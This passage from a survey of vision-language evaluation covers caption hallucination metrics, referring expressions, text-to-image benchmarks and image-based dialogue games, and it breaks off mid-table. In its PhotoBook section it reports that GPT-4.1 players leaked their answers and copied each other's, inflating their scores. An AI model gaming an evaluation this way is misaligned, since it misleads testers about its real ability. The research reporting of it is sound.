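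For an image of a boy and a bear, the caption "A boy" gets a perfect CHAIR score but is almost useless. "A boy in a red shirt biting a bear" also gets a perfect score, even if the shirt color and the biting are wrong, because CHAIR checks only whether the boy and the bear are in the image. Researchers have since extended the idea of hallucination to properties and relations, but *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still focuses on objects in captions because they give the clearest right and wrong answers.

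The first version of CHAIR also penalises longer captions. If 4% of a model's mentions are false and the errors are independent, a caption with five objects contains an error 18% of the time and one with twenty objects 56% of the time, though the model is equally reliable in both. The usual set-up hides some of this effect by limiting caption length. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), for example, models describe 500 COCO photographs "in detail" but have to stop at 140 tokens. All 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested wrote captions that averaged more than 140 tokens.

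### People and judge models as scorers

Instead of scoring captions with a formula, researchers can ask people to judge them. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first had annotators rate detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the ratings agreed poorly because most captions covered the main content. They then showed annotators two captions of the same photograph and asked which was better. The guidelines told annotators to penalize invented objects heavily and to ignore style. This produced 6,522 choices among captions by 14 models and by people. GPT-4o's captions did as well as the human ones or better, while most open models did worse.

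Different annotators independently judged 400 pairs and agreed 78% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so this is only about 56% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different views about what in a picture deserves emphasis. The preferences also aren't tied to any particular use of the description. A full account of the boy's hair, shirt and sofa may win the comparison, but "the boy with the bear" would be more useful to someone who only wants to tell this photograph from the next one in an album.

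The automated version of CapArena uses a judge model, which is cheaper than human judges, to compare a model's captions with those of three baseline models. Its ranking correlates at 94.3% with the human ranking, and a run costs about $4. CapArena also found that CLIPScore failed entirely on detailed captions. METEOR, an overlap measure, agreed fairly well with people on single pairs of captions but ranked the models wrongly because it systematically favoured some of them.

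Agreement on individual captions is harder to interpret. Researchers usually report Kendall's τ, which is roughly the percentage of caption pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people minus the percentage it puts in the opposite order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 33 metrics this way in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* Their judges were three small open models that rated each caption from 0 to 9. On the three newest sets of human ratings, the judges that also received human captions ranked first.

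Much of that agreement comes from easy cases. In one of these sets, Polaris, about a quarter of the ratings are the lowest possible, mostly for captions that do not belong to the picture. Zhang and colleagues show that spotting these captions accounts for about 70% of the best metric's τ. Comparing each caption with the human-written captions, without the picture, separated nearly all of these mismatches from the rest. On the remaining captions, the judges agreed with a person's rating better than the other raters did, but the other raters reached a τ of only 31.

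*EXPERT* (2025) reports the same split for a GPT-4o judge on Pascal-50S, a set of caption pairs. When one of two human-written captions belonged to another picture, the judge agreed with people 99.7% of the time. When both captions were correct, it agreed 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A metric trained on human ratings can also score well because its training data include the test samples. Zhang and colleagues found 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, with their ratings, in the training data of a metric called Pearl. When Pearl was trained without those samples, it fell from first place on Polaris to twelfth.

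Judge models catch some errors that other metrics miss. One caption mentioned two women where the photograph showed a woman and a man. Metrics based on vector similarity or trained on human ratings placed it near the top, while the judge placed it low, as people did. But judges can also overrate a fluent caption with one false detail. In an example from *Rigel* (2026), a caption wrongly describes a girl as jumping. People gave it an average score of 0.63, while two judge-based metrics gave it 0.91 and 0.82. *Rigel* uses the example to show the merits of a new metric, which gave 0.74, so the example is poor evidence of how often judges make this mistake.

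Most of these sets also contain short captions, and *BEiTScore* (2026) argues that they mainly test whether a caption fits the picture overall. Even people disagree considerably when they rate long captions. In *VELA* (2025), individual raters reached a τ of about 50 against the reference judgments for descriptiveness and about 25 for fluency.

### How much of a scene models describe

Huang and colleagues test captions with questions instead of rating them. They divided 346 images into regions, had two models write multiple-choice questions about each region, and had three annotators check all of them. This left 25,650 questions, or about 74 per image. Each of 13 models then wrote a caption in reply to "Please describe this image in detail." A language model answered the questions from the caption alone, and could reply that the caption did not contain the answer.

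The share of questions the reading model answered measures how much of the scene the caption covers. The share of those answers that were right roughly indicates the caption's accuracy, though the model can misread a correct caption or guess. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Wrong answers per image |
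|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 3.7 |

The models differ greatly in coverage but hardly at all in accuracy. Captions from Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) were more than three times as long as those from GPT-4o (2024) and led to twice as many right answers, but also to more than twice as many wrong ones. A reader who relies on the longer captions therefore meets more errors, even though each statement is about as reliable. All five models now have successors.

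Coverage depends on when a model stops writing as well as on how well it can describe an image. GPT-4o might have covered much more if the prompt had asked for 500 words. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it described the regions the questions were based on and wrote some of the questions.

### Plausible captions and specific ones

Models can also guess objects from the scene when they write captions, as with the glove and the baseball field. A model that recognises a kitchen can mention a stove and a sink without checking for either, and will usually be right. Some models even describe images that were never supplied. On CapProbe, models did relatively well at identifying the type of scene and the objects in it, and worst on counts, properties and camera angle. Guessing from the scene would produce this pattern, because a kitchen suggests a stove but not the number of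 cups. Difficulty in seeing would also produce it, because counting cups is harder than recognising a stove.

Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by having models complete sentences like the one about the women on the beach. They measured how strongly each model preferred its own wrong word to the right one when it had only the text. In all five models, the stronger this preference, the less often the model chose correctly with the picture. The models were small, and completing a sentence is a narrower task than writing one, so the effect in free captions could be larger or smaller.

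The training data encourages some of these habits. People leave out much of what is obvious to them, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that captions tend to omit words about space and time unless someone asks for them. The training data may therefore include many pictures of a dog in front of a sofa but few captions that use the words "in front of".

One remedy is to score how well a caption distinguishes its picture from others, since a caption that fits any beach will not identify a particular beach photograph. Kapur and colleagues used CLIPScore to rank 5,000 COCO photographs by their fit to a given description. With the human captions, the right photograph ranked 27th on average. Padding the captions, so that three girls playing a video game became "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity", lowered the average rank to 34th. Adding details from the other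 human captions raised it to 12th.

In a test with 30 people, participants preferred the detailed captions to padded ones of the same length. When Kapur and colleagues put a false detail into each of 37 correct captions, their average place in a ranking by CLIPScore fell from 17th to 31st. Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, did best, at about 8th. This is some evidence against the idea that such captions are merely plausible, but the ranking covers only differences that CLIP can detect.

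### Phrases that have to pick out one thing

A referring expression is a stricter test, because the alternatives are in the same picture and a listener either finds the target or doesn't. Suppose the target is a dog and the picture shows one other animal. "The dog" is enough if the other animal is a cat, but if it is also a dog, the phrase is still true and the listener has to guess.

The Rational Speech Act framework, which Kapur and colleagues draw on, describes a speaker who weighs the listener's chance of success against the effort of speaking. The table scores each phrase as log₂(chance of success) − 0.1 × words, where the penalty of 0.1 per word is invented.

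| Phrase | Beside a cat | Beside a brown dog | Beside another black dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| The black dog | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| The dog on the left | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each of the three phrases is best in one column, but all three are accurate in every column. A caption metric that checks only whether the words fit the dog therefore gives no basis for choosing a different phrase in each case.

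In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well models make this adjustment. They marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and collected phrases referring to it, three written and two spoken by people and others generated by models. Other people then saw the photograph without the mark and could click on the object they thought the phrase meant, report several possible matches, or say they couldn't find it.

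| Speaker | Found by listeners | When nothing else of its kind was there | When others of its kind were there | Listener saw several matches | Words that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| People, writing | 89.3% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 83.3% | 48.1% | 24.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 51.7% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 31.5% | 52.8% |

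GPT-4o was the best of the models tested. Its descriptions were longer than necessary, yet often lacked the words needed to distinguish the object from its neighbours. Asking for brevity removed useful words along with useless ones. For a black dog with another dog nearby, people produced phrases like "The black dog in the front", while one model produced "Black gardening glove".

The 89.8% figure probably exaggerates the waste. Ma and colleagues marked the target for GPT-4o with a red box, and GPT-4o's replies often began "The object in the red box is". Those words are useless to a listener who sees no box, but they come from the way the test presents the target. The box less easily explains the drop from 83.3% to 48.1%, since it was there in both cases.

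Ma and colleagues also made simple pictures of two shapes in which "the left one", "the smaller one", "the lighter one" and "the square one" would all identify the target. People chose a feature more often when it was more conspicuous, and they tended to prefer position. Three versions of LLaVA, an open model, responded much less to changes in how conspicuous a feature was and used position less.

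People also have a reason to be brief that models lack. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) points out that producing words takes people effort, and that language models have no equivalent unless a prompt or training supplies one.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to supply it through training. Their speaker was Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its phrases averaged 15.4 words, and people who heard them clicked on the right object 75.2% of the time. Human phrases averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time.

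When Wright and Suhr rewarded Molmo only for a simulated listener's success, its phrases had a success rate of 86.0% but grew to an average of 18.1 words, and listeners took more than twice as long to find the target as they did with human phrases. They then rewarded it for moving the simulated listener's estimated gaze towards the target. One version achieved 80.0% with an average of 9.5 words, and another achieved 75.5% with 4.0 words. No version produced phrases that were both as short and as successful as people's. The shortest phrases sometimes had too little detail, such as "Bottom-left" where a person had said "bowl on bottom left".

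Both studies used older or smaller models than the best current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. Ma and colleagues' results still show why the choice of score matters. Scored against human phrases, GPT-4o's phrases got a CIDEr score of 0.03, while brief phrases from another model, CogVLM-Grounding, got 41.4. But listeners found the target from 59.8% of GPT-4o's phrases and 33.5% of CogVLM-Grounding's. CLIPScore was higher for GPT-4o's phrases than for human ones.

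Replacing the human listener with a model doesn't solve the problem. In one photograph of several cookies, GPT-4o described the target as "a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface" on a checkered cloth. The listener model chose the right cookie, probably because it was the most prominent one. Human listeners reported several matches, because the phrase left out the cookie's position in front, which people had mentioned.

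### Description as evidence of word understanding

Free description mainly gives evidence of the first of the four abilities, applying words to things. Calling the boy's shirt "teal" unprompted is stronger evidence than choosing "teal" from a list, because no option could have suggested the word. But a caption that omits the colour does not show that the model cannot name it, since the model may have left it out as unimportant. Only a question about the shirt would show whether it could name the colour.

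The test is little evidence of drawing inferences from words, because the score seldom depends on them. A referring expression that a human listener follows is evidence of the third ability, getting something done with words. GPT-4o scored only 48.1% when similar objects were nearby, far below the human 91.7%. The speaker in these tests gets no reply, so the tests can't show the fourth ability, adjusting to a partner.

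Scoring a description is less certain than scoring a choice because the result also depends on the scorer. In Ma and colleagues' study, people's spoken phrases scored 32 points higher than GPT-4o's with human listeners, but 23 points higher with a listener model given the same phrases and photographs. The listener model agreed with the human listeners on only about two thirds of individual phrases.

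## Producing images from words

Suglia and colleagues' definition of generative tasks leaves out drawing a picture from a sentence. This task tests the understanding of words in a way that captioning doesn't, because a picture has to show details that a caption can omit, such as the colour of a ball. A picture of "a red cube left of a blue ball" must include some number of cubes and balls, each with a colour and position that anyone can compare with the sentence.

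Most image generators have one part that turns the prompt into vectors and another that draws a picture to fit them. In diffusion models, the most common type, the drawing part starts from random noise and removes it in small steps.

### Detectors and question answering

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks generated pictures with an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". To check a count, the program counts the boxes. To check "left of", it compares the centres of two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colour, it cuts out the object, makes the background grey and has CLIP choose among basic colour words. A picture passes only if everything matches the prompt. The program's judgements agreed with people's on 83% of images, and people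 agreed with one another on 88%. No generator at the time got more than 15% of the position prompts right.

By 2025 GenEval's detector was rejecting many correct images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators. GenEval gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, and it missed a plain dining table in a newer generator's picture. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but the human judgements also suggest that GenEval's scores were too low.

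The main alternative is to ask a vision-language model questions about the picture. TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions, and the score is the share answered correctly. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability of "yes". Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, uses one question for each object, property, count and relation in the prompt and averages the probabilities of the right answers.

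### From one sentence to a score

A generator given the prompt "a red cube left of a blue ball" might draw both objects well but put the cube on the right. Soft-TIFA would divide the prompt into five facts. The probabilities below are invented.

| Fact to check | Judge's probability that it is true | How a judge could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cube | 0.98 | GenEval's detector has no category for cubes |
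| The cube is red | 0.95 | Background visible through holes in an object can mislead the colour check |
| There is a ball | 0.98 | A detector may miss a ball drawn in an unfamiliar style |
| The ball is blue | 0.95 | The judge may confuse the two objects' colours |
| The cube is left of the ball | 0.05 | The judge may say "yes" without checking positions |

This picture scores zero under a strict rule, but TIFA would give it 4/5, or 0.80. Soft-TIFA gives it 0.78 using the ordinary average and 0.53 using the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole picture is right, yet this wrong picture scores 0.53. The estimates run high. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the estimate was 44.6%, whereas people judged 31.0% of its pictures fully correct.

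If the judge tended to say "yes" and put the last fact at 0.60, the geometric mean would rise to 0.88. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) found a judge with this problem in a study of GoT-R1-1B, a small generator that plans a box for each object before it draws. Swapping the two boxes in the plan reversed the layout of the pictures. The share of pictures that a detector marked correct fell from 75.0% to 47.7%, but the score from BLIP, an older question-answering model, rose from 61.8% to 68.1%. On individual pictures, the detector agreed with the majority of human raters 81% of the time, BLIP 57%, and the more recent Qwen2.5-VL 84%. The choice between detectors and questions seems to matter less than the quality of the model that answers.

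Both methods can also fail to check part of the prompt. GenEval checks numbers only for its counting prompts, and Soft-TIFA has no question for the word "a". A picture with three red cubes left of a blue ball would probably pass either test, even if the prompt asked for "a red cube".

Longer prompts sharply lower the strict score. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 facts each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Alibaba's Qwen-Image did best, getting 85.3% of the facts right, but it got every fact right in only 35.8% of pictures. Most of this drop can be explained by the number of chances to make a mistake, without assuming a failure to combine words. If each fact independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, 38% of the pictures would be fully correct, averaged over the eight prompt lengths.

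### GenOlympiad

Simple prompts no longer distinguish the best image generators from one another, so *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 hard ones. They cover nine areas: quantity and precision, hidden calculation, physical consistency, spatial and 3D reasoning, legible text, symbolic systems such as circuits and sheet music, consistency across distant parts of a picture, requests that go against common sense, and world knowledge. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131.

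For the dice, Gemini 2.5 Flash helps put a box around each die and checks the boxes, trying again if they are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 questions that needed this locating step, the verdicts agreed with people's 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the same model answered without locating anything.

Hu and colleagues compared 25 systems: 21 image generators, two language models that draw by writing code, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts. The table gives strict scores, the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement.

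| System | Text | Quantity | Spatial | Hidden calculation | World knowledge | All nine axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, second run | 25.6 | 12.7 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
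| Nano Banana | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 | 27.5 | 40.5 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest among the image generators, and the open generators all scored 3.5 or less. Newer releases from the leading companies did better overall, but their gains varied by axis. Nano Banana Pro gained 29 points over Nano Banana on hidden calculation and 6 on spatial prompts, while OpenAI's generators improved most on text and spatial prompts and hardly at all on hidden calculation. Small differences on one axis are unreliable, because GPT-Image-2.5's world knowledge score changed by almost 5 points between two runs.

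The comparison between releases is also biased, because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that were hard for five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-1.5 but not GPT-Image-2.5. They acknowledge that this may lower the scores of those five, so some of OpenAI's latest gain could come from the selection. They also dropped a picture from the score when the locating step failed, which happened more often with weaker generators. If most of the dropped pictures were bad, the weaker generators' scores are too high.

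GenOlympiad scores correlate strongly with three public rankings in which users choose the better of two images. This is weak evidence that the benchmark measures word understanding, since generators that improve overall tend to make pictures that are both prettier and more accurate. Nano Banana Pro, the most accurate generator, ranked only in the middle of the three rankings.

A low score here is weak evidence of how a generator would handle ordinary requests, because the prompts average 199 words and some ask for things like a molecule drawn from its chemical notation. A generator can fail them and still interpret "red" and "left" correctly.

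### Leaving something out

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested a simpler kind of request, such as "a non-red cup". Their 4,800 prompts specified whether each statement about an object should be true or false in the picture. The objects had to appear, so a generator could not pass by leaving out the cup. They scored the pictures with detectors because the judge models they tried agreed less with people when a question contained a negation, such as whether a bench was "non-wooden".

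Eleven open generators drew colour prompts with one statement correctly 85.0% of the time on average, but only 31.3% of the time when the statement was negated. Most cups are not red, so a generator asked for a non-red cup should usually pass even if it ignores "non-red" completely. The low score suggests that "red" influenced the drawing and "non-" mostly did not. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

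A pass is harder to interpret, for the same reason. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that an absent colour doesn't show that the generator understood the negation, and suggest comparing it with a prompt that doesn't mention the colour, a control they have not yet run. The weakness is clearest for prompts such as "not in front of", where 55.5% of the passes came from pictures in which the program could find no clear depth order.

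### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

A generator may draw a yellow banana because its training pictures contain thousands of them. Harnad's zebra example suggests controlling for this by asking for combinations that the model has rarely seen. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) matched each of 113 rare pairs of concepts with a common pair. Ten open generators scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones.

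Familiarity therefore helps, but accounts for a fairly small part of success on these prompts. Some of the drop may come from the judge model, since the models tested on ContraSense also did worse on strange pictures.

The drop was much larger when Lei and colleagues changed a law of nature. Each scenario has a normal prompt, one that changes a law and states the visible result, and one that changes the law without stating the result. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the open generator FLUX.2-dev scored 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29 on the three versions, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67. The scoring rule exaggerates the fall, especially for weaker generators, because a scenario counts as zero on the second and third versions if the first scores below 0.5.

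Outsiders don't know exactly which combinations a commercial generator was trained on, but researchers can control the combinations by training small models themselves. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that models fail more often on new combinations as more combinations are left out of the training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that training on more combinations helps more than training on additional pictures of the same ones. Both results suggest that these models learn to combine words partly from the variety of their examples, so a model that succeeds with "a red cube" and "a blue ball" may still fail with other pairings.

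### Prompts rewritten by a language model

Many systems have a language model expand the prompt before the generator draws the image. For the 23 dice, the expanded prompt could specify sixteen dice showing six and seven showing five, which total 131. The generator still has to draw those dice, but it doesn't have to interpret "add up to".

GenOlympiad measures the effect of rewriting prompts by keeping the image generator fixed. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 overall and from 6.5 to 55.8 on hidden calculation. The gain on hidden calculation came from the language model's reasoning. On spatial prompts, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting, made almost no difference overall, so the benefit depends on which model rewrites the prompts.

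In GenEval 2, rewriting the prompts with GPT-4o nearly doubled the share of fully correct pictures from FLUX.1-dev, from 15.3% to 29.5%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's share only from 31.0% to 32.3%, perhaps because Gemini already works out the details that rewriting spells out. Outside testers of a commercial system often can't tell whether it does this before drawing, so it is safest to treat its score as a measure of the whole system.

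### Drawing errors and misunderstood words

A generator can produce a wrong picture because it misinterpreted the words or because it failed to draw what they describe. Gonuguntla could separate the two causes because GoT-R1-1B produces a written plan before it draws. About 94% of its pictures matched the layout in the plan, but only 79.7% of the plans matched the layout in the prompt, so most of the errors came before the drawing started. Replacing the plans with correct ones that kept the objects well apart raised the share of correct pictures from 75.0% to 88.3%.

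Plans for "left of" were correct 98% of the time and plans for "right of" about 55%, even when the two phrases described the same layout. The planner tended to put whichever object came first in the sentence at the top left. A correct picture of "a red cube left of a blue ball" is therefore poor evidence that the model understands "left", unless it can also draw "a red cube right of a blue ball".

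This is one small model, and most generators have no written plan to inspect. Another approach is to check whether a generator handles the same words in easy prompts. In *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (Han and Zhang, 2026), Qwen-Image drew the right objects, with the right colours and in the right direction, for 187 of 192 two-object prompts. It scored 60.6% on *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a broader spatial benchmark, and 1.6% on GenOlympiad's spatial prompts. Its failures on the harder tests are unlikely to come from not knowing "left" or "above".

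Han and Zhang also found that a supplied layout can override the words. When an adapted Qwen-Image worked from text alone, adding a sentence specifying a minimum gap between the objects raised success by 37 points. When they also gave it two regions lying close together, the same sentence added only 7 points, although most of the pictures made with those regions had the right objects in the right order and lacked only the gap.

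GPT-6 Astra's score of 40.5 shows that a system can satisfy many GenOlympiad prompts if it can place shapes exactly with code. But it is a different model from the image generators, so its score doesn't show how much of their failure is due to drawing. Comparing drawing with recognition in the same model gives better evidence. In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models often recognise animals and landmarks that they draw badly.

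### Abilities a correct picture can show

A correct picture is mainly evidence of the first of the four abilities, applying words to things. The evidence is strongest when the combination is unusual, the generator also gets the reversed prompt right, and no language model has rewritten either prompt. Drawing and matching test different parts of a word's range. A generator that has learned only one typical shade of teal can draw a teal shirt every time, but it might not match the word to a greener shirt. A generator that used "teal" for any blue or green would eventually draw a navy shirt and fail, if the judge could tell the two colours apart. GenEval's colour check could not, because it uses only basic colour words.

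Some prompts also test the second ability, making inferences. To draw "a non-red cup" reliably, a generator has to accept blue and white but not red. To draw the result of a changed law, it has to work out what would follow from the change. If a language model rewrote the prompt first, that model may have made the whole inference.

These tests give only weak evidence of the third ability, getting something done with words. The generator responds to a request, but only with a picture, whereas Wittgenstein's builder, when he calls "Slab!", needs his assistant to bring him an actual slab. As with descriptions, nobody replies, so the tests give no evidence of the fourth ability, adjusting to a partner.

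## Conversation about images

If an album contains two photographs of a boy with a bear, the caption "a boy with a bear" fits both. A reader can't ask the writer which one is meant, but in a conversation the listener can ask "Which shirt?" and hear "The teal one". The next time the photograph comes up, "teal shirt" may be enough to identify it.

Psychologists study this with reference games. A director knows which pictures are the targets and has to get a guesser to find them among similar ones. Neither can see the other's pictures. In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs match the same objects over several rounds. One partner proposed a description of an object, and the other accepted it or suggested a change. Once they had agreed on a description, they reused it and shortened it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners put in only as much joint effort as their purpose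 requires, and that an agreed description saves effort each time they reuse it.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a version of this experiment online with photographs of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and settled on "scary rodent" by the third. Another pair used "the one we worked hard on last time", which doesn't describe the basket at all, so it works only for two people who remember the same conversation. Human pairs matched about 80% of the baskets in the first round and over 90% in the fourth, using fewer words each round.

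### Why a dialogue format is not enough

In Visual Dialog, a model ranks 100 candidate answers to a question from a recorded chat about a photograph. The task seems to test this ability. The earlier turns should matter, because a question like "About how many?" makes sense only to someone who knows that the previous question was about skiers.

People depended on the earlier turns less than one might expect. When Das and colleagues tested people with parts of the input missing, those who had the photograph but not the earlier turns put the recorded answer among their first five choices 82.5% of the time. Those who had the earlier turns but not the photograph did so 70.5% of the time, slightly better than the best model of the time with both (69.4%).

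Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, then showed how far a program could get without the image or the earlier dialogue. They turned each question and answer into a list of 300 numbers by averaging standard vectors for its words. Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, found patterns in how questions and their answers varied together. The program ranked the 100 candidate answers by how well each correlated with the question. It took about two seconds to train and had roughly a ninetieth of the parameters of the neural networks it was compared with.

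It came close to the best systems on mean rank, the average position of the human's answer in the list, but was clearly weaker on other measures. The human's answer was among its first ten 58% of the time, compared with about 72% for the leading models. Das and two colleagues objected that only mean rank supported the comparison.

Massiceti and colleagues replied that the rank of one recorded answer is often arbitrary. For "Does she have long hair?", the recorded answer was "No", which the program ranked 41st, behind replies such as "No, it is short hair". They are right that such a ranking penalises good answers. But the program was not given the image, so it would have ranked the same replies just as high if the woman's hair had been long.

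Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, measured how much the earlier turns of a conversation improved a stronger model's answers. Their main score, NDCG, is higher when the model puts all the candidate answers that people rated as relevant near the top of its ranking. The model scored 70.8 without the earlier turns, 72.2 with them, and 64.1 with them but without the photograph. They also showed online workers a question and its photograph and asked whether they could answer without the rest of the chat. The workers needed the chat for only a small share of the questions.

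Agarwal and colleagues found that the score also encourages generic replies. When they trained their best model further on the relevance ratings, its NDCG rose by 12 points, but it ranked the human's own answer first only 27% of the time, down from 51%.

### Games in which the players need each other

In Visual Dialog, the next question is recorded in advance, so the model's answer cannot change it. GuessWhat?! and PhotoBook avoid this by giving each player information the other lacks.

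In GuessWhat?!, the player looking for the partner's object has to choose yes-or-no questions that rule out as many objects as possible. "Is it a person?" is more useful when half of the remaining objects are people than when only one of many is. The player also has to combine the answers. After "yes" to "Is it a person?" and "no" to "Is he sitting?", only the people who are not sitting are left.

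PhotoBook requires players to describe photographs and remember earlier descriptions. According to *Detecting Referring Expressions in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), three of each player's six photographs are highlighted, and the player has to find out which of those three the partner also has. All the photographs in a game show the same two kinds of thing, such as people and umbrellas, so naming the main objects is rarely enough to identify one. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) quotes a player who wrote "I have a little boy holding a phone to a teddy bear". Photographs reappear over the five rounds, and Haber and colleagues found that information from earlier in the chat was particularly important for interpreting the later, shorter descriptions.

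### Models playing PhotoBook

In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues had two copies of the same model play PhotoBook together and compared the games with the human record. Three models played 50 games each, stopping after three rounds. Both players mark three photographs per round, so a perfect game earns 18 points and random marking earns 9 on average.

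| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.52 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 806 | 15 |

People used between four and five words per turn, while GPT-4.1 used more than fifty. People gave a partial description, waited for a reaction and continued from there, but the models described whole photographs at once. The human score rose over the three rounds, and the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell.

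GPT-4.1's score looks close to the human one, but part of it came from copying. The models sometimes revealed their marks during the chat, and the partner then copied them. Suppose one player's correct marks are common, different, common. Copying them earns the partner a full score if the partner's correct marks are the same, but loses a point if they are different, different, common.

The right answers matched in 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more, out of six, in those rounds than in the others. For people the difference was tiny (0.06 in the paper's figure caption, 0.08 in its text), so the rounds with matching answers were probably no easier in themselves. If GPT-4.1 had scored in every round as it did when the answers differed, its total would have dropped from 15.02 to about 13.8, barely above GPT-4o-mini's.

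A prompt that told GPT-4.1 not to share its marks reduced the difference to 0.26. The copying was therefore easy to discourage, but a tester who looked only at total scores would not have known to do so.

People and models may not have played quite the same game, because the models' prompt mentions six images but lists only three. CLIPScore, which rates how well a text fits a picture, did not help explain the results. People's descriptions scored lowest even though their games went best, because they dropped details that their partner no longer needed.

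### Finding out what is missing

A PhotoBook score combines describing, understanding and asking, and a low one doesn't show which of them failed. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, separated them by controlling how much the guesser knows at the start. Eight models played the guesser with four sets of pictures: dogs, two sets of baskets, and tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. GPT-5.4 played the director, working from descriptions that people had given in earlier experiments. There were four conditions:

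- In the description-only condition, the guesser reads a person's full description and chooses.
- In the full-description condition, it reads the same description but may ask questions first.
- In the vague-description condition, it starts with the least informative detail of the description (for the boy with the bear, perhaps "a child") and has to ask for more.
- In the questions-only condition, it starts with nothing, and the director answers only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

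The main experiment used 536 descriptions and produced 17,152 selections, and follow-up studies brought the total to 38,848. The table gives the percentage of targets that each model found. Choosing at random would find between 6% and 8% of them.

| Guesser | Description only | Full description, may ask | Vague description, may ask | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
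| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
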